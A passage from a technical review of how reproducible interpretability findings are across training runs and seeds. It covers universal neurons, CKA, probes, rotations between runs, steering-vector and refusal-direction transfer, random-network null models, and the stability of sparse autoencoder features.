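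Much of what recurs between training runs is a property of the neuron population as a whole. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, become more common after the middle of the network. In the last layers, neurons that lower such scores largely replace them. Gurnee and colleagues found this from the neurons' output weights, without matching neurons between runs. A recipe claim about the kinds of neurons in each layer can therefore hold even when very few individual neurons have counterparts in other runs.

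### When universal neurons appear and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on GPT-2 small at three points in training. The average share of neurons that were universal with respect to another run was 4.74 percent at step 100,000, 5.56 percent at step 200,000 and 5.71 percent at step 300,000. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were. The first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so most universal neurons must have formed before then.

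Ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas ablating "all non-universal neurons" changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94 percent of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. If the team instead ablated a smaller sample of non-universal neurons, the result depends on how they chose it. Universal neurons have unusually large weights, so a fair control group would contain the same number of neurons, from the same layers and with weights of similar size.

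Gurnee and colleagues left open whether larger models have fewer universal neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied this in models of up to 30 billion weights. They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

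Their explanation is that a neuron recurs across models if a single important feature dominates it, while a neuron that mixes many minor features is hard to match because each model mixes them differently. In one test, a matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

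The two studies count different things. Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation, and their models differ in much more than the seed. Gurnee and colleagues found fewer universal neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1,250) than in GPT-2 small (about 1,530). Part of that difference could come from the baseline, because a higher baseline leaves fewer neurons above the cutoff even if the matches are equally good.

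### Comparing whole layers with CKA

CKA, which Bali and colleagues used for the residual stream, does not require matching neurons. Let X and Y be tables of activations from two models, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. In its simplest form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

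Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that CKA reliably identifies which layers correspond in networks trained from different starting weights, while canonical correlation analysis, an older measure, does not. A high CKA value is much weaker evidence that individual neurons correspond, because CKA ignores any rotation of the activations. Suppose one model has 512 neurons with independent activations of equal variance, and a second model's activations are a random rotation of the first's. CKA is exactly 1, but each neuron in the second model is a mixture of all 512 in the first, so its best correlation with any single one of them is typically only about 0.16, by the formula for the best match by luck.

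CKA also gives most weight to directions with high variance. Suppose each of two models has one shared feature with variance 10 and 20 features of its own with variance 1, all independent. Then CKA is

10² / (10² + 20·1²) = 0.83,

although 20 of the 21 features, with two thirds of the total variance, have no counterpart in the other model. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicating features or rescaling them unequally changes the score too. A network can therefore get a different CKA score without gaining or losing any information.

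### Probe scores across ten seeds

A probe tests for one chosen property, so a large shared feature can't hide differences in the rest. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of text, including sentence structure, sentiment and topic, on all 50 Pythia runs, ten at each size. Each probe takes as input a weighted average of all the model's layers. The new runs come with about 7,000 checkpoints, so the team could track probe results as the models trained.

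They scored each probe by its F1 and by its codelength, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. Codelength includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that succeeds only with many finely tuned weights scores poorly. They divided each codelength by the codelength for the same model before training.

Both scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly leveled off by step 10,000. The curves were similar across seeds. Models with more than 100 million weights had relative codelengths 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller models on properties of meaning, such as sentiment, but the smaller models did about as well on grammar.

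The team's scores show that probes can extract about the same amount of information from each run. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that token representations remain similar across seeds. A third measure, the subspace angle, compares the subspaces that probes read, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run. An angle of 0 degrees means that two probes read the same subspace, and 90 degrees means that their subspaces have nothing in common. The angle fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training under every seed, but two runs can stabilize at the same rate and still end up with probes that point in unrelated directions.

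The runs also differ in their individual answers. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each finished run with seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5, even though average accuracy was consistent across runs.

### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were outliers whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped suddenly. The team summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, whereas the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers departed from the usual order well before their accuracy fell, but predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

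A researcher who picked one of the ten largest runs at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier. The team's outlier rule could also miss some. It flags a run only if its accuracy on a task is more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten. If two runs fail equally badly and the other eight score the same, the failed runs are exactly two standard deviations from the average, so the rule flags neither.

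### Why probes can agree in accuracy but not in direction

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in activation space. Probes with different directions can be equally accurate. Suppose a property s is either 1 or −1, and e is unrelated noise. In one run, the two activations are s + e and e, so subtracting the second from the first recovers s. In another run, they are s + e and −e, so adding them recovers s. Both probes are perfectly accurate, but their weights, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are perpendicular.

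The difference between the average activations for s = 1 and s = −1 is (2, 0) in both runs. This class-mean difference shows where the property appears, while the probe's weights also depend on which noise the probe has to cancel. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two in 150 probes on two language models. The direction in which the activations vary with the probe's output had a median cosine of 0.99 with the class-mean difference, but only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other with the probe's weights. The weights also varied more than the class-mean difference with the choice of training questions.

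Small training sets make a probe's direction less stable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. With so few examples, many directions separate the two classes perfectly, and the one the probe learns depends on which examples are in the sample. A researcher should therefore check that a direction is stable within one model before interpreting a difference between two models.

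### A rotation between runs

Even a stable direction can have different coordinates in another run. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that the residual streams of retrained models differ mainly by a rotation, based on nine runs of Pythia-70m and on small transformers that check brackets. Given tables A and B of two runs' activations on the same text, McCann uses a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation R that minimizes ‖A·R − B‖.

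The main test uses an SAE trained on one run to reconstruct another run's activations. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. In Pythia, it averaged between −2.11 and 0.75 without the rotation, depending on the layer. Applying the rotation raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

A high reconstruction score is weak evidence that two runs share features. In the bracket models, the SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations almost as well (0.94 to 0.98) as it reconstructed another run's rotated activations (about 0.98 to 0.99). The score may show only that the rotation lines up the directions of high variance. McCann's comparison of individual features is more informative. In Pythia, the correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs averaged at most 0.08 before the rotation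 and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer, so the rotation recovers some of the correspondence between features but leaves much of it missing.

McCann also argues that R is a uniformly random rotation. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For d = 512, the average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation would give about 32. But any rotation with a diagonal sum near zero gives the same value, including one that merely reorders the axes. McCann's other main test compares eigenvalues, and a reordering that moves the axes in long cycles could pass that too. McCann does rule out a plain reordering, because R is almost as far from the nearest one (29.6) as from the identity. The two residual streams are therefore not relabeled copies of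 each other, but these tests do not establish that the rotation is uniformly random.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. The SAE dictionaries from different Pythia runs matched closely before any rotation was applied, with average best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the runs differed by a random rotation, dictionaries of 4,096 directions should match only by chance, at about 0.18. McCann interprets this to mean that the dictionaries align but the SAE encoders do not. The dictionaries may instead match because the SAEs started from the same random dictionary and never moved far from it. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds would test this.

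### Steering vectors in another run

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. McCann built such vectors from the differences between class means in one training run and added them unchanged to models from other runs. In the bracket models, which shared fixed input and output weights, the results fell into three groups.

- A vector that changes the model's count of open brackets worked about equally well in every run.
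- A vector that stops the model from reporting an invalid string needed about four times the strength in other runs.
- A vector that strengthens the signal for closing brackets had no effect in its own run at a low strength, but cut accuracy by 18 points in the others.

McCann calls the third outcome "inverted", although the vector's measured effect was larger in the other runs, not reversed.

The Pythia runs share no weights, and all three vectors tested there were "inverted" at every strength, changing next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much in other runs as in their own. This measure doesn't capture which predictions change, so a vector that disrupts the model can score higher than one that steers it precisely. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disruption.

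McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another run, but reports no experiment with rotated vectors, so the transfer of steering vectors between retrained models is still a prediction.

### Mapping directions between different models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (November 2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues did test mapped directions, though between different models. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they used unlabeled prompts to fit a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. Unlike a rotation, such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

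They then transferred three tools to the target model: a direction that makes a model refuse requests, a direction used to score whether an answer is correct, and a sentiment probe. For the two directions, they measured recovery, which is the effect of the transferred direction divided by the effect of the target model's own direction.

| Tool | Map from ordinary questions | Map with added task prompts |
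|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, recovery | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness direction on ARC (science questions), recovery | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness direction on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), recovery | 77% | 98% |
| Sentiment probe, accuracy (the target's own probe: 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect, so the carried direction did not work just by disturbing the model. A map fitted only on arithmetic word problems recovered 2 percent. A linear map can learn where to send a direction only if its training prompts vary along that direction, and arithmetic problems don't vary in harmfulness. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised the average recovery of refusal to 102 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that such poor coverage explains why some earlier maps failed outside the subject they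 were fitted on.

The refusal result is less useful in practice than it looks from the number because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who has the harmful and harmless prompts could compute a refusal direction directly in the target model. The other two tools save more work, because the transferred versions outperformed anything the team could build from the target's unlabeled activations.

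This study doesn't measure variation between training runs of one recipe. But if a linear map works between models from different families, one would probably also work between two retrained models. McCann's rotation is a sensible first map to try, and the same controls would show whether it is enough.

### Neuron, direction, subspace or information

Algebra partly explains which level recurs best across training runs. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W. Replacing h with A·h and W with W·A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A. If two runs differ only by such an A, a linear probe can recover the same information from both. Relative distances between inputs' activations match only if A is a rotation, possibly combined with uniform scaling. Individual neurons match only if A just reorders and rescales them.

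Real networks restrict A, because a feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simple linear network the training procedure determines A, and therefore whether distances agree between runs. They also argue that studies of representational similarity often reach opposite conclusions about the same models because some use stricter criteria than others.

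Looser criteria are also easier to satisfy by overfitting. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and a general linear map has 262,144. Both can fit a small sample of activations from unrelated models, so a researcher has to test the fit on text that wasn't used to find it.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Neuron | About 1 to 5 percent recur across runs in the studies of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m |
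| Direction | Coordinates do not carry over directly. Fitted maps carry some directions between different models, but tests on retrained models are incomplete |
| Subspace | The two studies of image classifiers disagree |
| Decodable information | Probe scores are similar across ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes |

The evidence that subspaces are reproducible may be stronger in SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that groups of SAE features span similar subspaces under different seeds, even when the individual features rarely reappear.

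Decodable information recurs most consistently across training runs, but it supports the weakest claim, since a model may contain information that it never uses. A developer who monitors a model with a probe and then retrains the model can expect a new probe to be about as accurate as the old one, but should not expect the old probe's weights to work on the retrained model.

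## Explanations of networks that were never trained

After a network is retrained, a new probe can match the old one's accuracy simply because a probe would do just as well on an untrained network. Interpretability researchers can check for this by applying the same method to an untrained network, which is the control they usually mean by a "null model".

### Saliency maps and probes

An early and influential use of this control tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest attributions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomized.

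Even an untrained network can produce a convincing attribution map. One simple method multiplies each pixel's brightness by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that pixel. If the image is a white bird on a black background, the black pixels have zero brightness, so their attribution is zero whatever the weights are. Every network, trained or not, therefore produces a bird-shaped map, and a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will find it convincing.

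*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomized representations of text. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and a probe can learn which of these vectors belong to nouns.

A related control keeps the trained network and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2. The network cannot have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. High accuracy on real labels therefore means little unless it is well above the accuracy on arbitrary ones.

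### The dead salmon

The title of the 2025 paper refers to a neuroscience experiment. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and told it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of 5 percent, about one test in twenty gives a significant result by chance when there is no real effect.

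*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights. The team fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because a random network can contain real information about its input, so the probe's success may not be due to chance. The paper therefore argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives, including random computation.

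### A test against random networks

The paper's appendix turns this into a formal test. A researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and measures it on the trained network and on B networks with random weights. If n of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + n)/(B + 1).

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), the same limit as for the rerun band. But random networks need no training, so a researcher can use 100 of them and reach p = 0.01, whereas retraining a language model 100 times would usually be too expensive.

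The team ran the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the pretrained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks (p > 0.05), which means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The random networks probably did well because words such as "superb" and "awful" have distinct vectors even without training, and traces of them remain in the average over a sentence. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

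Only the middle layers of BERT remained significantly better than the random networks on parts of speech. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already available from the individual words, and random layers preserve it. The team therefore recommends considering how far the trained model outperforms the random ones, not just its accuracy.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That number is so large because the random networks hardly differ from one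 another, even though the trained layers add little information about location.

### Less drastic null models

Randomizing every weight destroys everything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists null models that destroy only part of what it has learned. These can help locate the source of a result.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it suggests if the result survives |
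|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Architecture and inputs | The result does not require training |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | Learned token vectors | The embeddings are enough |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | The rest of the trained network | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| An early checkpoint | The first part of training | The result forms early |
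| A random rotation of the activations | All information that a linear probe can read | The result does not depend on individual neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained network | The probe can fit labels that mean nothing |

Zafar and colleagues used the third kind of null model when they gave text classifiers random top layers. Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures of neurons, which resemble the rotation.

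A null model is useful only if it removes the property that the claim describes. Randomly rotating the activations can therefore test a claim about single neurons, but not one about a linear probe's accuracy, which rotation leaves unchanged.

### What random networks cannot rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail.

- Estimation error: the result would change with another seed or sample, or is one lucky success among many tests.
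- Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when a researcher looks for a small circuit but the behavior depends on most of the network.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher finds that a probe can read a property and reports that the network computes it.

Retraining can reveal part of the first problem, and comparison with random networks can reveal much of the last. Neither method solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four. Its example is a network that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If we switch off either unit, the output is still correct, so the other unit alone passes the usual test for a circuit.

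A different intervention helps to choose between these two circuits. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. Comparison with random networks would not help, and neither would retraining if every run learned the same two pathways.

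### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs produce too many features for people to label, so researchers often have a language model describe them and score the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores depend on training. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on three randomized versions of each. One version was the model at step 0, before any training. The other two replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random ones that had the same mean and variance, except that one kept its trained embeddings.

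The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and wrote a description of the feature. A language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores on this task overlapped for trained and random networks. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

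The control suggests that the high scores come from features for individual words. In an ordinary random transformer, a word enters as the same vector every time, so the SAE can learn a feature for it. One feature in layer 20 of a randomized model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automated description was much more abstract: "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

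Some algebra shows why random layers need not destroy this structure. Suppose the activations are x = D·z, where only a few entries of z are nonzero at a time. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z,

which is a combination of new directions with the same few active entries. An SAE can look for those entries after the multiplication as well as before it. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

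They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something learned in trained models, but they do not rule out that SAEs do. A simple measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features of random models mostly responded to only one or a few. Some features in the trained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

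The overlap in scores is also limited. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which SAE measures distinguished trained from random networks, for one-layer language models and for models that play chess. They repeated their own measurements with five seeds only for the 70-million-weight model.

The results also depended on the choice of random weights. By several measures, the re-randomized models were more similar to the trained models than the step 0 models were. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who used only step 0 as the null model could therefore mistake an effect of weight size for a learned feature.

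*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, kept its random weights. A third version let each dictionary direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

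On real language model activations, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting chosen concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). High scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

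Good scores for the version with movable directions are compatible with substantial learning, however. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to that feature. In the main experiment, which has 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match to a feature by chance would be only about 0.1.

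### Random networks also vary

Studies that compare vision networks with the human brain show why one random network may not be enough. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used network activations to predict brain scans of eight people who viewed the same 515 images. They identified patterns of brain response that recurred when a person saw an image again, then scored how much of these patterns the predictions captured, from 0 to 1. For each architecture, they compared one pretrained network with four random ones.

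| Architecture | Pretrained network | Average of four random networks | Range of the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0.551–0.672 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.496–0.636 |
| VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.498–0.626 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 0.770 | 0.513 | 0.507–0.519 |

A researcher who used a single random ResNet-18 could have estimated the benefit of pretraining as anything from 0.055 to 0.176. One random network would have been enough for the vision transformer, but a researcher would have had to try several to know that. Although every pretrained network beat all four of its random counterparts, the test described above gives p = 1/5 for each architecture.

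Sometimes the untrained network even appears better. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small image classifiers with brain scans of three people. For every pair among 720 images, the study measured how differently a network responded to the two images and how differently the brain did, then correlated the two sets of differences. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the correlation averaged 0.053 over five seeds for untrained networks and 0.022 for trained ones. Both correlations are low, and comparing the images by brightness alone gave 0.054.

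In a follow-up study from November 2026, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, traced this lead to the way the first study had prepared the brain data. The recordings shared a common pattern, which the first analysis had left in. Suppose each recording is g times the shared pattern plus a pattern of its own, and that all these patterns are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between two recordings is then

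g²/(g² + 1).

The similarity is 0.5 for g = 1 and 0.9 for g = 3, even though the images' own patterns have nothing in common. Two images can therefore look similar just because both produce a strong response. Response strength dominated the comparisons between images in the brain data. It dominated them more in the untrained networks than in the trained ones, which made the untrained networks look more like the brain.

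Removing the shared pattern reduced the untrained networks' lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, the trained networks were ahead in all eight people under the standard normalization, but the untrained networks were ahead in all eight when Leutenegger left the shared pattern in. The trained networks did better under a method that directly predicts the brain responses, for all five seeds in the first dataset and in all eight people in the second. Under one other distance measure, the untrained networks are still ahead in the first dataset, and the reason is unclear.

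More seeds would not have exposed the original error, because the analysis compared every network with the same badly normalized brain data.

### Needing training and recurring between runs

Whether a finding requires training and whether it recurs between runs are separate questions, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Recurs between runs | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Needs training | Trained networks predict V1 responses better than untrained ones, for all five of Leutenegger's seeds | The number of attention heads sufficient for the Mary-and-John task, from one to about five in ten Pythia runs |
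| Appears without training | SAE features with descriptions that score well above chance | The share of reproducible brain responses that a random ResNet-18 captures, from 0.551 to 0.672 over four seeds |

The Mary-and-John circuits show why a comparison with untrained networks cannot replace retraining. An untrained Pythia model cannot do the task, so no set of its heads is sufficient, and all ten trained models would easily pass the comparison. A researcher who made only this comparison could still have mistaken the single sufficient head in one run for a property of the training recipe.

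The SAE scores show the reverse, since retrained models could all agree on a score that random models also reach. The features may still be real. A random transformer does represent "Stark" consistently, but that consistency comes from the text and the architecture rather than from training.

The rows of the table are not always clearly separate. For example, random ResNet-18s average 0.623 and the pretrained one reaches 0.727. In such cases the difference is the quantity to report, and its uncertainty depends on how much both random and pretrained networks vary. With four random ResNet-18s, the standard error of their average is about 0.03. Using a hundred would reduce it to 0.006, but adding random networks doesn't show how much pretrained ones vary.

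## Rerunning the interpretability tool on a fixed model

Interpretability tools have their own randomness, so their results can differ between retrained models even where the models themselves are the same. Researchers measure this effect by keeping one model fixed and rerunning only the tool with different seeds.

Suppose a tool gives one number per model, and ten retrained models, each analyzed once, have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tool's randomness is independent of the model, the variances add:

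σ²(observed) = σ²(model) + σ²(tool).

Suppose a tool's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across models from different training runs. If repeated tool runs on a single model have a standard deviation of 4 points, differences between the models account for only √(25 − 16) = 3 points. A researcher who skipped the reruns would attribute all 5 points to training.

### SAE dictionaries from different seeds

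For each feature, an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which is the feature's direction in the dictionary. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They were TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active features on each token and set the rest to zero.

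Paulo and Belrose used a strict matching rule:

1. Pair the features of the two SAEs one to one, so that the average cosine between paired decoder vectors is as high as possible.
2. Pair them again using the encoder vectors.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 percent. Chance can't explain the overlap on Pythia-160m, since the best of 32,768 random directions in its 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. Matching each feature with its nearest neighbor, even when several features had the same one, gave almost the same share.

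Training SAEs with more seeds uncovered more of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Unmatched features can still be interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated description scored 0.87 out of 1, although its cosine similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Features found in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a single SAE evidently misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

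### More features, smaller share

When Paulo and Belrose varied the number of features in their Pythia-160m SAEs, they found that a smaller share of features matched between seeds in larger dictionaries. They describe this as SAEs diverging with scale. A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer matching features, however, because larger dictionaries have more features in total.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an account that could explain this pattern.

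They assume that the model has a fixed set of true features and that each input uses only a few. From this they prove that a nearly optimal dictionary of size m then recovers every feature i that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A small dictionary therefore recovers the most common features, and larger ones keep these and add rarer ones.

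The guarantee covers a smaller share of the dictionary as the dictionary gets wider. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 64 times as wide has about eight times as many guaranteed features, so the guaranteed share is about one eighth as large. The real share is probably larger, since SAEs in simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

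The theorem does not prove that language models have such features, but one test supports the account. In SAEs trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, about 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. If the account is right, SAEs trained with different seeds could share common features and differ on rare ones, which is compatible with the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose found.

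### Features that rarely reappear

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures reproducibility for each feature separately. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 features each and k = 64. A feature's reappearance probability is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. This probability averaged about 0.75. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

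Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automated descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

To test how much the unstable features matter, the team removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are less active. Even so, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Researchers who use an SAE only to summarize activations can therefore tolerate some instability, but those who interpret a particular feature need to know whether that feature is stable.

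The team suspected that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different directions within the same region of activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 general features almost every time, but the directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

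This happens because many sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane. The point (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also a single step along the diagonal. An SAE can use either description, so the plane is reproducible even though the directions within it are not.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also captured most of the space spanned by another SAE's unstable features. This evidence is less striking than in the artificial data because that space is large. By the team's measure, the unstable features fill about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, about 60 percent of a direction's squared length. Agreement on the first few directions is more informative, but it could partly reflect directions in which all of GPT-2's activations vary strongly.

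The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features was far lower than in the trained model, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Rerunning the SAE thus distinguished a trained model from a random one, which the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied often could not do. Stability in the trained model does not show whether a retrained GPT-2 would have the same features.

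### Training length and type of SAE

Training an SAE for longer makes its features more reproducible, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability rose along an S-shaped curve for k = 64 and k = 128, but stayed near zero for k = 256 regardless of training length.

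Good reconstruction is weak evidence that training has run long enough. In the small transformer that Liu studied, reconstruction error stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

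Agreement can also rise temporarily because of how the SAEs are trained. Some recipes restart "dead" features, which are never active, during training. In Liu's experiment, this raised the average best-match cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Stopping at epoch 10 would have given a misleadingly high measure of agreement.

The type of SAE matters too. The table gives results from the GPT-2 study for SAEs of the same width.

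| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
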